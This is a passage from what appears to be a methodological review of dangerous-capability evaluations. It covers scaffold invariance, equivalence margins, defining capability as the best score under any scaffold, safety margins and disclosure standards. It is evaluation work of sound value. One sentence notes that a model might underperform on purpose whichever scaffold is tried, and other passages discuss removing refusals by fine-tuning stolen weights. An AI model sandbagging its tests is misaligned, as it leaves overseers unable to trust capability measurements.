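A test that finds no significant difference between two scaffolds does not show that they are equivalent, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The evaluator chooses the largest difference that would be harmless, called the margin, and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Liu and Han used this method to compare coding scaffolds, with a margin of 5 points.

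Gringras preregistered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points for tests of safe behaviour. ReAct and the scaffold with a critic each lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 0.8 percentage points across six models and four benchmarks. Both scaffolds passed the equivalence test, although both differences were statistically significant. With more than 60,000 responses, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

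Scores can be invariant on average even when a scaffold changes each model's score, because opposite effects on different models can cancel out. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Showing that two scaffolds score within a narrow margin of each other takes a lot of data. Suppose two scaffolds are equally good and, as in Liu and Han's reruns, give different results on 13% of tasks. With *n* tasks, the 90% interval extends about 1.645 × √(0.13/*n*) on each side of the measured difference. For the 40 exercises in CyBench, that is 9.4 points, so a single run per scaffold could not show that the scaffolds are within 5 points of each other, even if their scores were identical. Ten runs per exercise would reduce the 9.4 points to about 3, if the disagreements are mostly run-to-run noise.

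### A protocol for testing invariance

These methods suggest the following procedure for an evaluator who wants to know whether one cutoff can serve several scaffolds.

1. State the claim and choose the scaffolds to match it. A claim about attackers needs scaffolds that attackers could obtain, and these should differ in design as well as in name.

2. Run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. This crossed design lets the evaluator separate model, scaffold and interaction. Include models close to the cutoff, because agreement on much weaker models may not extend to stronger ones.

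3. Pin the exact versions of the model, scaffold, tools and grader, along with the token budget. Check the records afterwards as well. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because a different Gemini model had produced them.

4. Rerun every combination on every task. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* draws on 14,400 scores but has only one for each combination of conditions, so it cannot separate the most complex interaction from random error. HAL has largely the same limitation.

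5. Set the equivalence margin before seeing any results, and base it on the decision. If evaluators would treat 45% as safely below a 50% cutoff, a scaffold effect of 5 points could reverse their decision, and the margin has to be smaller than that.

6. Compare the scaffolds for each model separately before averaging. Accept one cutoff only if the difference stays within the margin for every model near it. Compare the spread between reruns too, since an erratic scaffold causes more wrong decisions.

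7. Test individual tasks for DIF and read the transcripts of those that stand out, to tell faults from real advantages.

The evaluator should also check that the models' scores differ. In the trade-records test that Zhang and colleagues examined, seven models submitted identical data in the original scaffold. Scores from two such scaffolds would agree perfectly but give no information about the models.

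A study with six models, four scaffolds, 40 exercises and ten runs of each combination would need 9,600 runs. This would cost about $96,000 at the $10 average that AISI paid for long hacking runs. A large developer or a government institute could afford that, but most academic groups could not.

### Obstacles

Even a fully crossed study would have few models and scaffolds, and adding tasks cannot make up for that. If evaluators estimate the standard deviation between scaffolds from only four scaffolds, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, assuming a normal distribution. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.879 despite tens of thousands of responses.

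Combinations of model and scaffold are often missing for reasons related to the results. A company may run its own models only in its own scaffold, or leave out a pairing that works badly. Hardy and colleagues show that a study can still work with some combinations missing if enough models and scaffolds overlap. But if a study runs only Claude models in scaffold A and only GPT models in scaffold B, no statistical method can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's without further assumptions.

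Floor and ceiling effects, which arise when models fail or solve nearly every task, can make scaffolds look more alike than they are. Converting scores to log-odds spreads out very low ones, but this can make a test look more informative than it is. SciCode has the second-highest reliability for ranking models in the HAL table, even though every model scored below 10% on it. Its reliability was lower when Hardy and colleagues analysed the raw scores. Tests for severe capabilities often start with scores this low, so evaluators may need easier tasks of the same kind to detect any scaffold effect.

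Related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Successive versions from one developer may share training data and habits of tool use, and HAL counts one network at two reasoning settings as two models. Suppose a study has nine models in three families of three, and the scaffold effects within a family have a correlation of 0.6. The average effect is then about as precise as an average over four unrelated models (9/(1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 4.1). Hardy and colleagues found that removing any one model hardly changed their results, but each time, the removed model's close relatives stayed in the data. Leaving out a whole family at a time would better test whether the findings extend to models from other developers.

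## Can the best score under any scaffold define a capability?

When two scaffolds give different scores, an evaluator could define the model's capability as its best score under any scaffold, without having to decide which one measures the model correctly. A scaffold that limits the model would then not affect the result, as long as the evaluator also tries one that doesn't.

Defining a capability as the best score under any scaffold suits safety policy because attackers choose their own scaffolds. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 10% of attempts with each of 19 scaffolds and in 80% with a twentieth. The average is 13.5%, but an attacker who uses the twentieth scaffold succeeds 80% of the time. Once one attacker finds that scaffold, others can copy it.

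*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, defines a capability by average performance over a range of questions and prompts, which must stay significantly above a baseline and hold up when the wording changes slightly. That standard is sensible for a product, since customers phrase their requests in many ways, but an attacker needs only one wording that works and can reuse it.

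The same paper separates latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. For a safety threshold, even this distinction depends on the attacker, because someone with the weights and enough money for fine-tuning can add an ability the model lacked.

### What it takes to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) examine the best score under any scaffold as a philosophical definition of capability. They believe most researchers already accept a version of this definition, in which a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions, including the prompt and the scaffold.

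Reliability matters because almost anything can succeed once by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of writing the correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it has the ability to answer.

They think reliability is still not enough, because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. A man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake may have memorised those particular vases, or the forgeries may happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, a model told to always output 57 will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?" A search for the best conditions would readily pick such a prompt, since it gets full marks.

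Harding and Sharadin therefore count only the outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task. They call this "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. One way to check for it is to change the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". On their account, a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

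This supports testing versions of a model that seldom refuse, since a model that refuses isn't trying, and so its refusal is no evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin admit that their account has trouble with a hypothetical model whose safety training works so well that no prompt could make it try. The account might still credit that model with the ability. For a safety threshold, whether the ability matters would depend on the attacker. People who can only send the model prompts couldn't make use of it, but someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away might.

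Attackers also don't care whether a success is a coincidence. GPT-6 Astra recalled a known browser flaw instead of exploiting the one it had been given, so it did not show that it could work out the attack it was asked for. But the recalled attack would still work against an unpatched browser. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in one setting. The man who memorised the vases could do useful work for an auctioneer who sells only those vases. As with web access, the wording of the threshold determines which kind of ability matters.

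Their account also limits the search for a maximum. They think that when scaffolding chains model calls in complex ways, it makes sense to treat the result as a new model. Astra with 64 subagents might already qualify. Some successes under "any scaffold" would then no longer belong to the original model. They regard the boundary as largely a convention and think evaluators should draw it where it is most useful.

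Many safety thresholds concern what people can do using a model, a question Harding and Sharadin leave for another paper. A definition of capability for those thresholds has to include the person using the model.

### An actor and a budget

Without a limit on resources, the best score under any scaffold has no fixed value. Given endless attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, even UNIFORM would eventually solve every task whose answer is a piece of text. The definition becomes useful only when it names an actor *a* with a certain amount of money, time and skill:

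*K*(*M*, *a*) = max *p*(*M*, *H*), over all scaffolds *H* in *S*(*a*)

*S*(*a*) contains every scaffold that the actor could build or obtain and afford to run. The true success rate *p*(*M*, *H*) is the share of tasks of the relevant kind that the system would solve over an unlimited number of runs. A measured score only estimates this rate. The value also needs a date, because *S*(*a*) grows over time.

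Evaluators can use this definition to plan a test. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes matching elicitation to different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in their skill with the techniques, subject knowledge and computing power. A chemist can write better questions about a synthesis than a novice and is better at spotting wrong answers. A test in which specialists write all the prompts will therefore overstate what a novice could get from the model.

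*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, similarly argues that if a paper doesn't report how the researchers elicited a capability, its claim describes only the configuration they tested.

A test of an unmodified system can miss what a modest effort would add. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end processor and no outside help. The attacker could raise a system's success rate on the InterCode hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting point, so a system that solved 50 exercises in 100 would then solve more than 70. The figure is dated, because the model was an open-weight release from 2024 and the exercises came from a contest for high-school students.

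An actor with many targets may prefer a scaffold with a lower success rate if it is much cheaper. Suppose one scaffold succeeds in 60% of attempts and costs $100 per attempt, while another succeeds in 55% and costs $1. With $1,000, the actor would get about 6 successes from the first and about 550 from the second. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cost differences this large when they analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where changing the scaffold can make the same accuracy up to about 100 times cheaper. The highest success rate is a suitable measure for an actor with one particular target, but for an actor with many, evaluators should estimate how many successes the actor's budget would buy.

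The number of attempts also depends on the target. Wei and colleagues contrast a login page that locks the account after several failures with a program that the attacker can copy and study in private. The chance of success at the first attempt matters most for the login page, while the chance of at least one success before the money runs out matters most for the copied program.

### When the scaffold supplies the ability

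A scaffold can contain the dangerous knowledge itself, for example as a finished attack that the model only has to launch, or it can pass the difficult parts to a stronger model. In either case the model being tested would get a high *K*(*M*, *a*) without contributing much, like the two leading models in the trade-records test, which scored barely higher than a script with no AI model. Wei and colleagues barred their imagined attacker from outside help because such help would have made it unclear whether the model had added to the risk.

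Barring all help is too strict for a real threat, because attackers do use manuals and other people's software. An alternative is to allow the help and then subtract what the actor could do anyway:

gain from the model = *K*(*M*, *a*) − *K*(*M*₀, *a*)

*M*₀ stands for whatever the actor has without *M*, which may be an older model or no model. The actor can choose a different best scaffold in each case. The rates in this table are invented.

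| Actor | Best success rate without the model | With the model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| Criminal group with three programmers | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| State hacking unit | 70% | 80% | 10 |

The state unit has the highest success rate, 80%, but gains least from the model. A developer who looked only at the best score under any scaffold would focus on that unit, even though the greater change in risk comes from the criminal group.

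The subtraction creates its own problem when several models are on the market. If two companies each release a model that raises the novice from 1% to 20%, each can argue that its model adds nothing because the other is already available. OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biology by comparing the model's help with the tools of 2021. A fixed date keeps the comparison stable, but each year the comparison becomes less informative about what one more release would change.

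### Errors in a measured maximum

Evaluators cannot try every scaffold in *S*(*a*), so even if they measured scores perfectly, the best score they found would be only a lower bound on *K*(*M*, *a*). Nobody can calculate how far below *K*(*M*, *a*) that bound is.

Measured scores are noisy, so the highest of several will be too high on average. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on its own set of 50 tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.16 × 7.1, or about 58%.

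With a cutoff of 55%, at least one of the five scaffolds would cross it about three times out of four, even though all five have true rates below 55%. The bias grows with more scaffolds and shrinks with more tasks. The next table gives the expected best score when every scaffold has a true rate of 50%.

| Scaffolds tried | 50 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 51% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
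| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

An evaluator who has a program rewrite the scaffold automatically could easily reach the last row.

The bias is smaller if all the scaffolds attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set then raises every score together, so only tasks on which the scaffolds get different results can make one look better than another. Two independent scaffolds with a 50% success rate would differ on half of their tasks. If they differ on only 13%, the rate that Liu and Han found on hard coding tasks, the bias shrinks to √(0.13/0.5), or about 51%, of its size, and the expected best of five scores falls from 58% to about 54%. The tasks may still be easier or harder than average, but that error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

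The usual remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another. Luck that helped the winner during selection does not carry over to the new tasks, so the second score is an unbiased estimate of its success rate. Wei and colleagues split 90 InterCode exercises into 54 for development and 36 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in both. Rerunning the winner on the original tasks would be a weaker check, since the scaffold may happen to suit those tasks.

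A scaffold can also overfit the selection tasks because its designers built it with those tasks in mind. Gundlach and colleagues warn that this may have happened with the specialised scaffolds in their data, most of which were built for one benchmark.

Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for each step, so the evaluator may choose the wrong scaffold. If two scaffolds have true rates of 50% and 60% and the evaluator compares them on 25 separate tasks each, the evaluator picks the better one only about three times out of four. The expected score on new tasks is then between 57% and 58%, so the split replaces an upward error with an underestimate of the 60% that the better scaffold would reach.

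An evaluator trying to rule out a capability might prefer the upward error, since a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed danger. But the evaluator can't rely on that error to offset an incomplete search. A hundred versions of one weak scaffold could produce an impressive best score by luck and still reveal nothing about a better design. The evaluator can calculate how much noise raises the best score, but not how much the incomplete search lowers it, because that depends on scaffolds nobody has tried.

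### Bounding people and bounding the model

The actor-and-budget definition assumes that a person is trying to misuse the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this case from one in which the model itself might behave dangerously. Redwood treats elicitation as a way to put an upper limit on performance, whereas OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound.

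"Human-bounding" elicitation estimates an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. The developer hires testers to stand in for the attackers and compares the two groups. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and both groups can read the same published research. If the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too.

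This argument puts a rough upper limit on *K*(*M*, *a*) without a complete search, which makes it the most practical answer to the problem of untested scaffolds. It isn't conclusive, because a weaker group can find an idea that a stronger one missed. It also works only for limited groups of attackers. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find any team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

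"Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously a model might behave if its real work brings out behaviour that the tests did not. The model works in its owner's ordinary software, which nobody chose in order to do harm, and meets situations that the evaluators didn't foresee. The relevant maximum therefore covers those situations, and the budget is whatever access the owner has given the model. Anthropic's threshold on misaligned AI calls mainly for this kind of bound, while its weapons thresholds call mainly for a bound on what people could elicit.

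To obtain such a bound, a developer can fine-tune the model on tasks that resemble the dangerous one and then test it on others. Redwood Research points out that this works only if whatever lowers the model's performance in the test also appears during fine-tuning, and fine-tuning removes it. Training on human demonstrations can itself lower a model's performance if the model does better with methods that people don't use. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI systems checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model might also underperform on purpose, whichever scaffold the evaluator tries.

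Redwood Research limits most of its analysis to deployments that do not change, but in practice scaffolds and training methods keep improving after the test.

### How much have models gained after testing?

The available studies measure different things, and most are so old that they are useful only as history. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and further training. It converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement.

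For example, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS did better on a coding test than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 10 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to answer each question. Most of the techniques they reviewed helped as much as increasing training compute by a factor of more than 5, and some by a factor of more than 20. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

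These factors are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reasons to pick tests on which their technique did well. Many gains applied only to a narrow kind of task, and combining several techniques will probably give a smaller gain than the product of their factors. The measure also fails when a scaffold makes a task possible for the first time, as the scaffolds that matter most for dangerous capabilities often do. No amount of extra training would let a bare model run a program or browse the web.

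In a March 2024 experiment, METR separated a developer's improvements from those that outsiders could add. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly in computing and question answering. In METR's simplest scaffold, the base model solved about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved about 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

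METR then tried to improve the released model with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders would find it hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer had competently trained it to work as an agent.

The result may understate what a determined group could do. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, left many obvious techniques untried and did not focus on dangerous tasks, for which OpenAI may have done less training. But METR also chose tasks of a difficulty likely to reveal differences between these systems, which could make every gain look larger. Despite these limits, the stage of training matters, so an evaluator who tests an early version of a model has to allow for the developer's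 remaining work as well as for that of outsiders.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports a much larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold, and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The higher score came from many teams competing on one benchmark, whereas METR's 8 points came from one team, measured on tasks it had not used during development.

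Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 at the two levels of elicitation: 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on CyBench. They think the gap on CyBench was smaller because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. A small gap between known scaffolds can therefore mean either that little improvement is possible or that few people have looked for it, and evaluators need to know which is true when they set a margin for cyberattacks.

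Simple scaffolds have since caught up faster than Pimpale and colleagues expected. They forecast that a simple scaffold would not reach 90% until January 2028. On all but the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored above 90% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Code added just 2 points. The gap had been 29 points for an older model.

In a more recent analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues used 18 models. Once they accounted for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the choice of model did. Most specialised scaffolds gave higher average accuracy than the leaderboard's general scaffold. But their data don't cover enough time to show how fast scaffolds are improving, which a developer needs to know when preparing for the next six months.

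### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin lowers the score at which a developer has to act, to leave room for improvements after the test. METR (2024) included one in an example protocol for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The margin was meant to cover the developer's progress before the next test and the work of malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they stole the weights. METR wanted a protocol that was not overly cautious and that a small team could carry out for a few million dollars.

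To set a margin, a developer has to estimate the score at which danger begins, how much the score will rise before the next test, and how uncertain the rise and the score are. Suppose danger begins at a score of 50%. Earlier models gained an average of 8 points in the six months after their tests, with a standard deviation of 4, and the test score has a standard error of 3. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. Adding two standard deviations to the expected gain gives a margin of 8 + 2 × 5, or 18 points, so the developer adds safeguards at 32%. If the errors are normally distributed, a model that scores just below 32% has about a 2% chance of becoming dangerous before the next test.

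With a margin this cautious, a model that scores 35% gets the safeguards even though it would on average reach only 43% within the six months. Testing more often allows a smaller margin, so fewer such models would get them. If the gains build up steadily and independently from month to month, testing every three months lowers the expected gain to 4 points and the margin to about 12.

A developer can build the margin into the pass mark instead. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 rules counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts, and the alarm threshold was passing at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeded 12% of the time on every task would have passed them all. The rule left plenty of room for better scaffolds, but it didn't show how large an improvement it covered.

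The measured gain from a scaffold also depends on the unit. A scaffold that raises a model's log-odds of success by 1 on every task lifts a 5% success rate to about 12% and a 50% rate to about 73%. The second gain is three times as large in percentage points. A margin in points that a developer estimated from very low scores will therefore be too small near a cutoff of 50%. Converting scores to log-odds before estimating the gain solves this if the gain in log-odds is about the same at every level of ability.

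Published policies give few such details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades the policies, quotes one developer as saying it may test more often or change its alert threshold if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The reviewers gave this developer 25% for explaining how it accounts for later improvements, and asked which improvements and forecasts the buffer was based on. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is large enough.

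### Why a margin may fail on the next model

A developer has to estimate the margin from earlier models, whose gains from a change of scaffold may be a poor guide to the next model's. In Starace's experiment, moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater on the harder GAIA questions added less than 2 points for GPT-5.5 but at least 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who had tested only GPT-5.5 would have thought a 10-point margin generous, but it would have been too small for Claude Opus 4.7. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, on GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold helped consistently, so a past gain there would be a safer guide.

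The gain may also change as models become more capable. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from a given technique, and AISI's larger token budgets likewise helped newer models more. But training can reduce the gain. Once a developer has taught a model to plan and check its own work, a scaffold that makes it do so adds less. This may partly explain why the gap on SWE-bench Verified closed. Because these two trends oppose each other, it is risky to predict even whether the gain will grow or shrink.

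One precaution is to base the margin on the largest gain among several recent models instead of the average. But the largest of several noisy gains is too high, for the same reason that the best of several noisy scores is, so each gain should be measured over many tasks and repeated runs. Another precaution is to test the new model in at least two quite different scaffolds before setting its margin. If its scores in those scaffolds differ by 15 points, a margin of 10 points for scaffolds that nobody has built yet is hard to justify.

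### When to test again

A margin covers only the improvements that the developer expected, so the developer should also specify when to test again. The simplest rule is a fixed interval, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but *S*(*a*) can also grow suddenly. Gundlach and colleagues mention that Claude Code's source code leaked by accident in March 2026, which gave outsiders a proprietary scaffold. A release of weights, a large fall in the price of computing or a new fine-tuning method could have a similar effect.

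Running a full set of dangerous capability tests after every such event would be expensive. A developer could instead keep a small, secret set of tasks and run the deployed model on it in each new scaffold that attackers could obtain. If the margin is 18 points and a new scaffold raises the score on the small set by 9, half of the margin is gone and a full test is due. The small set has to include tasks that the model has so far failed, since a better scaffold would show its effect on those. Because the set is small, each check also needs repeated runs.

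Monitoring can reduce the margin needed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who watch how customers use a model could notice a risky new scaffold and restrict access to it. Redwood Research expects periodic retesting to work as long as the software stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond when capabilities rise.

Neither approach works once the weights are public or stolen. The developer can still retest the model, but it can no longer add safeguards to the copies other people hold. Its margin would have to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as those copies are in use, and no study of past gains can show how large that margin should be.

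## Should evaluators report maximised scores, standardised scores or both?

For a threshold decision, evaluators should publish both a standardised and a maximised score, and base the decision on the maximised one. Outsiders can tell little from a safety margin unless they know how hard the developer searched for the score behind it. A margin of eight points might be generous after three months of elicitation and far too small after three days. Some people would rely mainly on one score or the other, and their reasons also affect what a report has to contain.

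### The case for a common scaffold

If two models run in the same scaffold with the same budget, the gap between their scores can't be due to one team working harder on its setup. The same is true of successive models from one developer, so standardised scores can show how fast capabilities are growing. Outsiders can also check standardised scores fairly easily. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers a common scaffold across nine benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models on coding tasks.

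In their position paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but warn that it may suit some models better than others. To support this, they ran three models twice each on 100 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no error recovery, the improved one compressed the history and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

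| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A leaderboard would put a different model first depending on which of the three scaffolds it used. Zhang and colleagues count six of nine comparisons in which the models' order reversed, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. They also chose models that were almost tied and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. Their finding that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models is therefore weak evidence about models that are further apart.

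Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. A model trained this way will do badly on a leaderboard that uses a different scaffold. In Liu and Han's own tests on hard coding tasks, each of three scaffolds scored highest with two of the seven models, and two tied on the seventh. Some of those leads were noise, but none of the three was clearly a neutral choice for a common scaffold.

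A more important concern for dangerous capability tests is that a common scaffold can make a model score far below its actual capability. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 46% on a small coding benchmark in SWE-Agent but only 12% in the leaderboard's general scaffold. A common scaffold can also become outdated as models change. If evaluators replace it, they have to convert the old scores before they can measure progress.

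### The case for the best score found

Attackers can use scaffolds other than the evaluator's common one. For this reason, UK AISI prioritises not underestimating dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's policy calls for the best available scaffolds.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, takes a position between the two camps in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, though the Network notes that many of the recommended practices apply to them too.

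A maximised score reflects the search for a good scaffold as well as the model. If one developer spends 80 hours searching for one and another spends 8, the first may report a higher score for a weaker model. UK AISI has tried to make its own searches more alike by giving its teams a common checklist. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and try a range of prompting techniques, and they report what didn't work as well as what did. Each model can then get its own scaffold from a similar search. The searches still aren't equal, because some engineers are better at finding scaffolds and a developer usually knows its own model best.

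#### Why a developer gains by stopping early

A company that tests a coding product has a strong reason to keep searching for higher scores, because they help it sell the product. In a dangerous capability test, a higher score can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so the company has a reason to stop while the score is still below the cutoff.

Suppose each week of search has an independent 15% chance of finding a scaffold that takes the model over the cutoff. A developer that searches for two weeks will find one with probability 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. For a developer that searches for ten weeks, the probability is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Both could truthfully call their result the best score they found.

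Developers can also stop elicitation early without meaning to mislead anyone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluators often work under intense time pressure because companies release models on aggressive commercial schedules. A team that planned four weeks of elicitation might get only one.

The best protection is to fix the amount of search before anyone sees a score, based on the resources the assumed attacker would have. Stopping once scores level off is a weaker safeguard, because a new design can bring a large gain after weeks without progress. The developer could also pay an outside team to continue the search for a fixed period. If that team quickly found a much better scaffold, the developer's own search was too short.

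### When the two scores disagree

Suppose a developer sets a 60% cutoff on a 400-task hacking test. It expects better scaffolds to add up to 8 points before the next evaluation, so it needs a score below 52% to rule the capability out. Its evaluators use 300 tasks to search for good elicitation methods and hold back the other 100. On those 100 tasks, averaged over four runs, the model scores 42% in the common scaffold and 57% in the best scaffold they found.

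If the developer had only the standardised score, it would add 8 points, get 50% and conclude that the model was safe. But the margin is for scaffolds that nobody has built yet, and an existing scaffold already adds 15 points. Adding the margin to the maximised score gives 65%, so the developer can't rule the capability out. It also hasn't shown that the model has the capability, because 57% is below the cutoff. It should add safeguards as a precaution and keep testing.

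Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because the 49.5% average would clear the model even though attackers can use the better scaffold. Allowing for measurement error would make the capability even harder to rule out.

How much further the score might rise depends partly on how the search went. Here are two searches that both end at 57%.

| Hours of search | Search X | Search Y |
|---|---|---|
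| 20 | 47% | 53% |
| 40 | 52% | 56% |
| 80 | 57% | 57% |

In search X, each doubling of effort adds 5 points, so another 80 hours would take the score to about 62% if the trend continued. In search Y, the gains have shrunk to 1 point, and more of the same work would probably leave the score below 60%. A reader who saw only the final score of 57% could not tell the two searches apart.

To draw this curve, the evaluators should save the best scaffold at each stage and score all the saved scaffolds on the held-out tasks at the end. If they checked the held-out tasks every 20 hours instead, the results would start to influence the search.

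The standardised score is still useful for planning. Suppose the previous model scored 30% in the common scaffold, so the new one has gained 12 points. If the next model gains another 12 points and a search again adds 15, it will reach 69%. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the developer has good reason to prepare stronger safeguards before it finishes training that model.

#### The four possible combinations

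The developer can use 52% as the line for both scores.

| Standardised score | Maximised score | What the two scores support |
|---|---|---|
| Below 52% | Below 52% | The developer can rule the capability out, provided the search matched the attacker's resources |
| Below 52% | 52% or more | The developer can't rule it out; a maximised score of 60% or more would show it |
| 52% or more | 52% or more | The developer can't rule it out; a standardised score of 60% or more would show it even in an ordinary scaffold |
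| 52% or more | Below 52% | The scores conflict, and the evaluators need to find out why |

Low standardised and maximised scores are reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to raise the maximised score. If the standardised score is 42% and the maximised score is 43%, there may be little room for improvement, or the evaluators may not have searched long enough to find it.

When the maximised score is high, the standardised score can help the developer judge which safeguards will work. If the model reaches 60% only in an elaborate scaffold, the developer may be able to spot customers who build one, but if an ordinary scaffold is enough, dangerous use may look much like normal use.

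The last combination should occur only if the evaluators leave the common scaffold out of their search or test the scaffolds on different tasks. For example, a model might score 55% on all 400 tasks with the common scaffold and 50% on the 100 held-out tasks with the scaffold chosen in the search. The standard error of the 50% is 5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The evaluators should run both scaffolds on the same tasks and rely on the higher score until they have.

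### What disclosure standards ask for

None of this reasoning is possible if a report gives only a model's name and a percentage. Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a "Harness Card", which describes the scaffold under seven headings:

- the computer environment and the limits on time and steps
- the tools and their error messages
- what the model sees and remembers
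- the control loop, including retries and stopping rules
- the logs
- the checks on the model's output
- permissions and human approval

The card doesn't require evaluators to use the same scaffold. It also has no entry for scaffolds they tried and rejected, so readers can't tell from it whether a search stopped early. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent people from choosing a scaffold to get the result they want.

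Gringras, who ran the experiments on answer format, also audited academic papers with Misha Salahshoor in *Frontier Lag*. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could analyse the full text of 4,766. The table shows how many of those papers reported each detail, counting only papers to which the detail applied.

| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
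| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

An AI model extracted these details, and some authors may not have mentioned tools because they used none. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that includes the scaffold, tools, prompts and number of runs. They want journals to reject papers that fail any of three core items: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the claims suit the kind of model tested. The scaffold isn't one of the three, so a paper could pass without naming it. Leaving it out may be acceptable for a study of exam questions, but not for a test of whether a model can break into a network.

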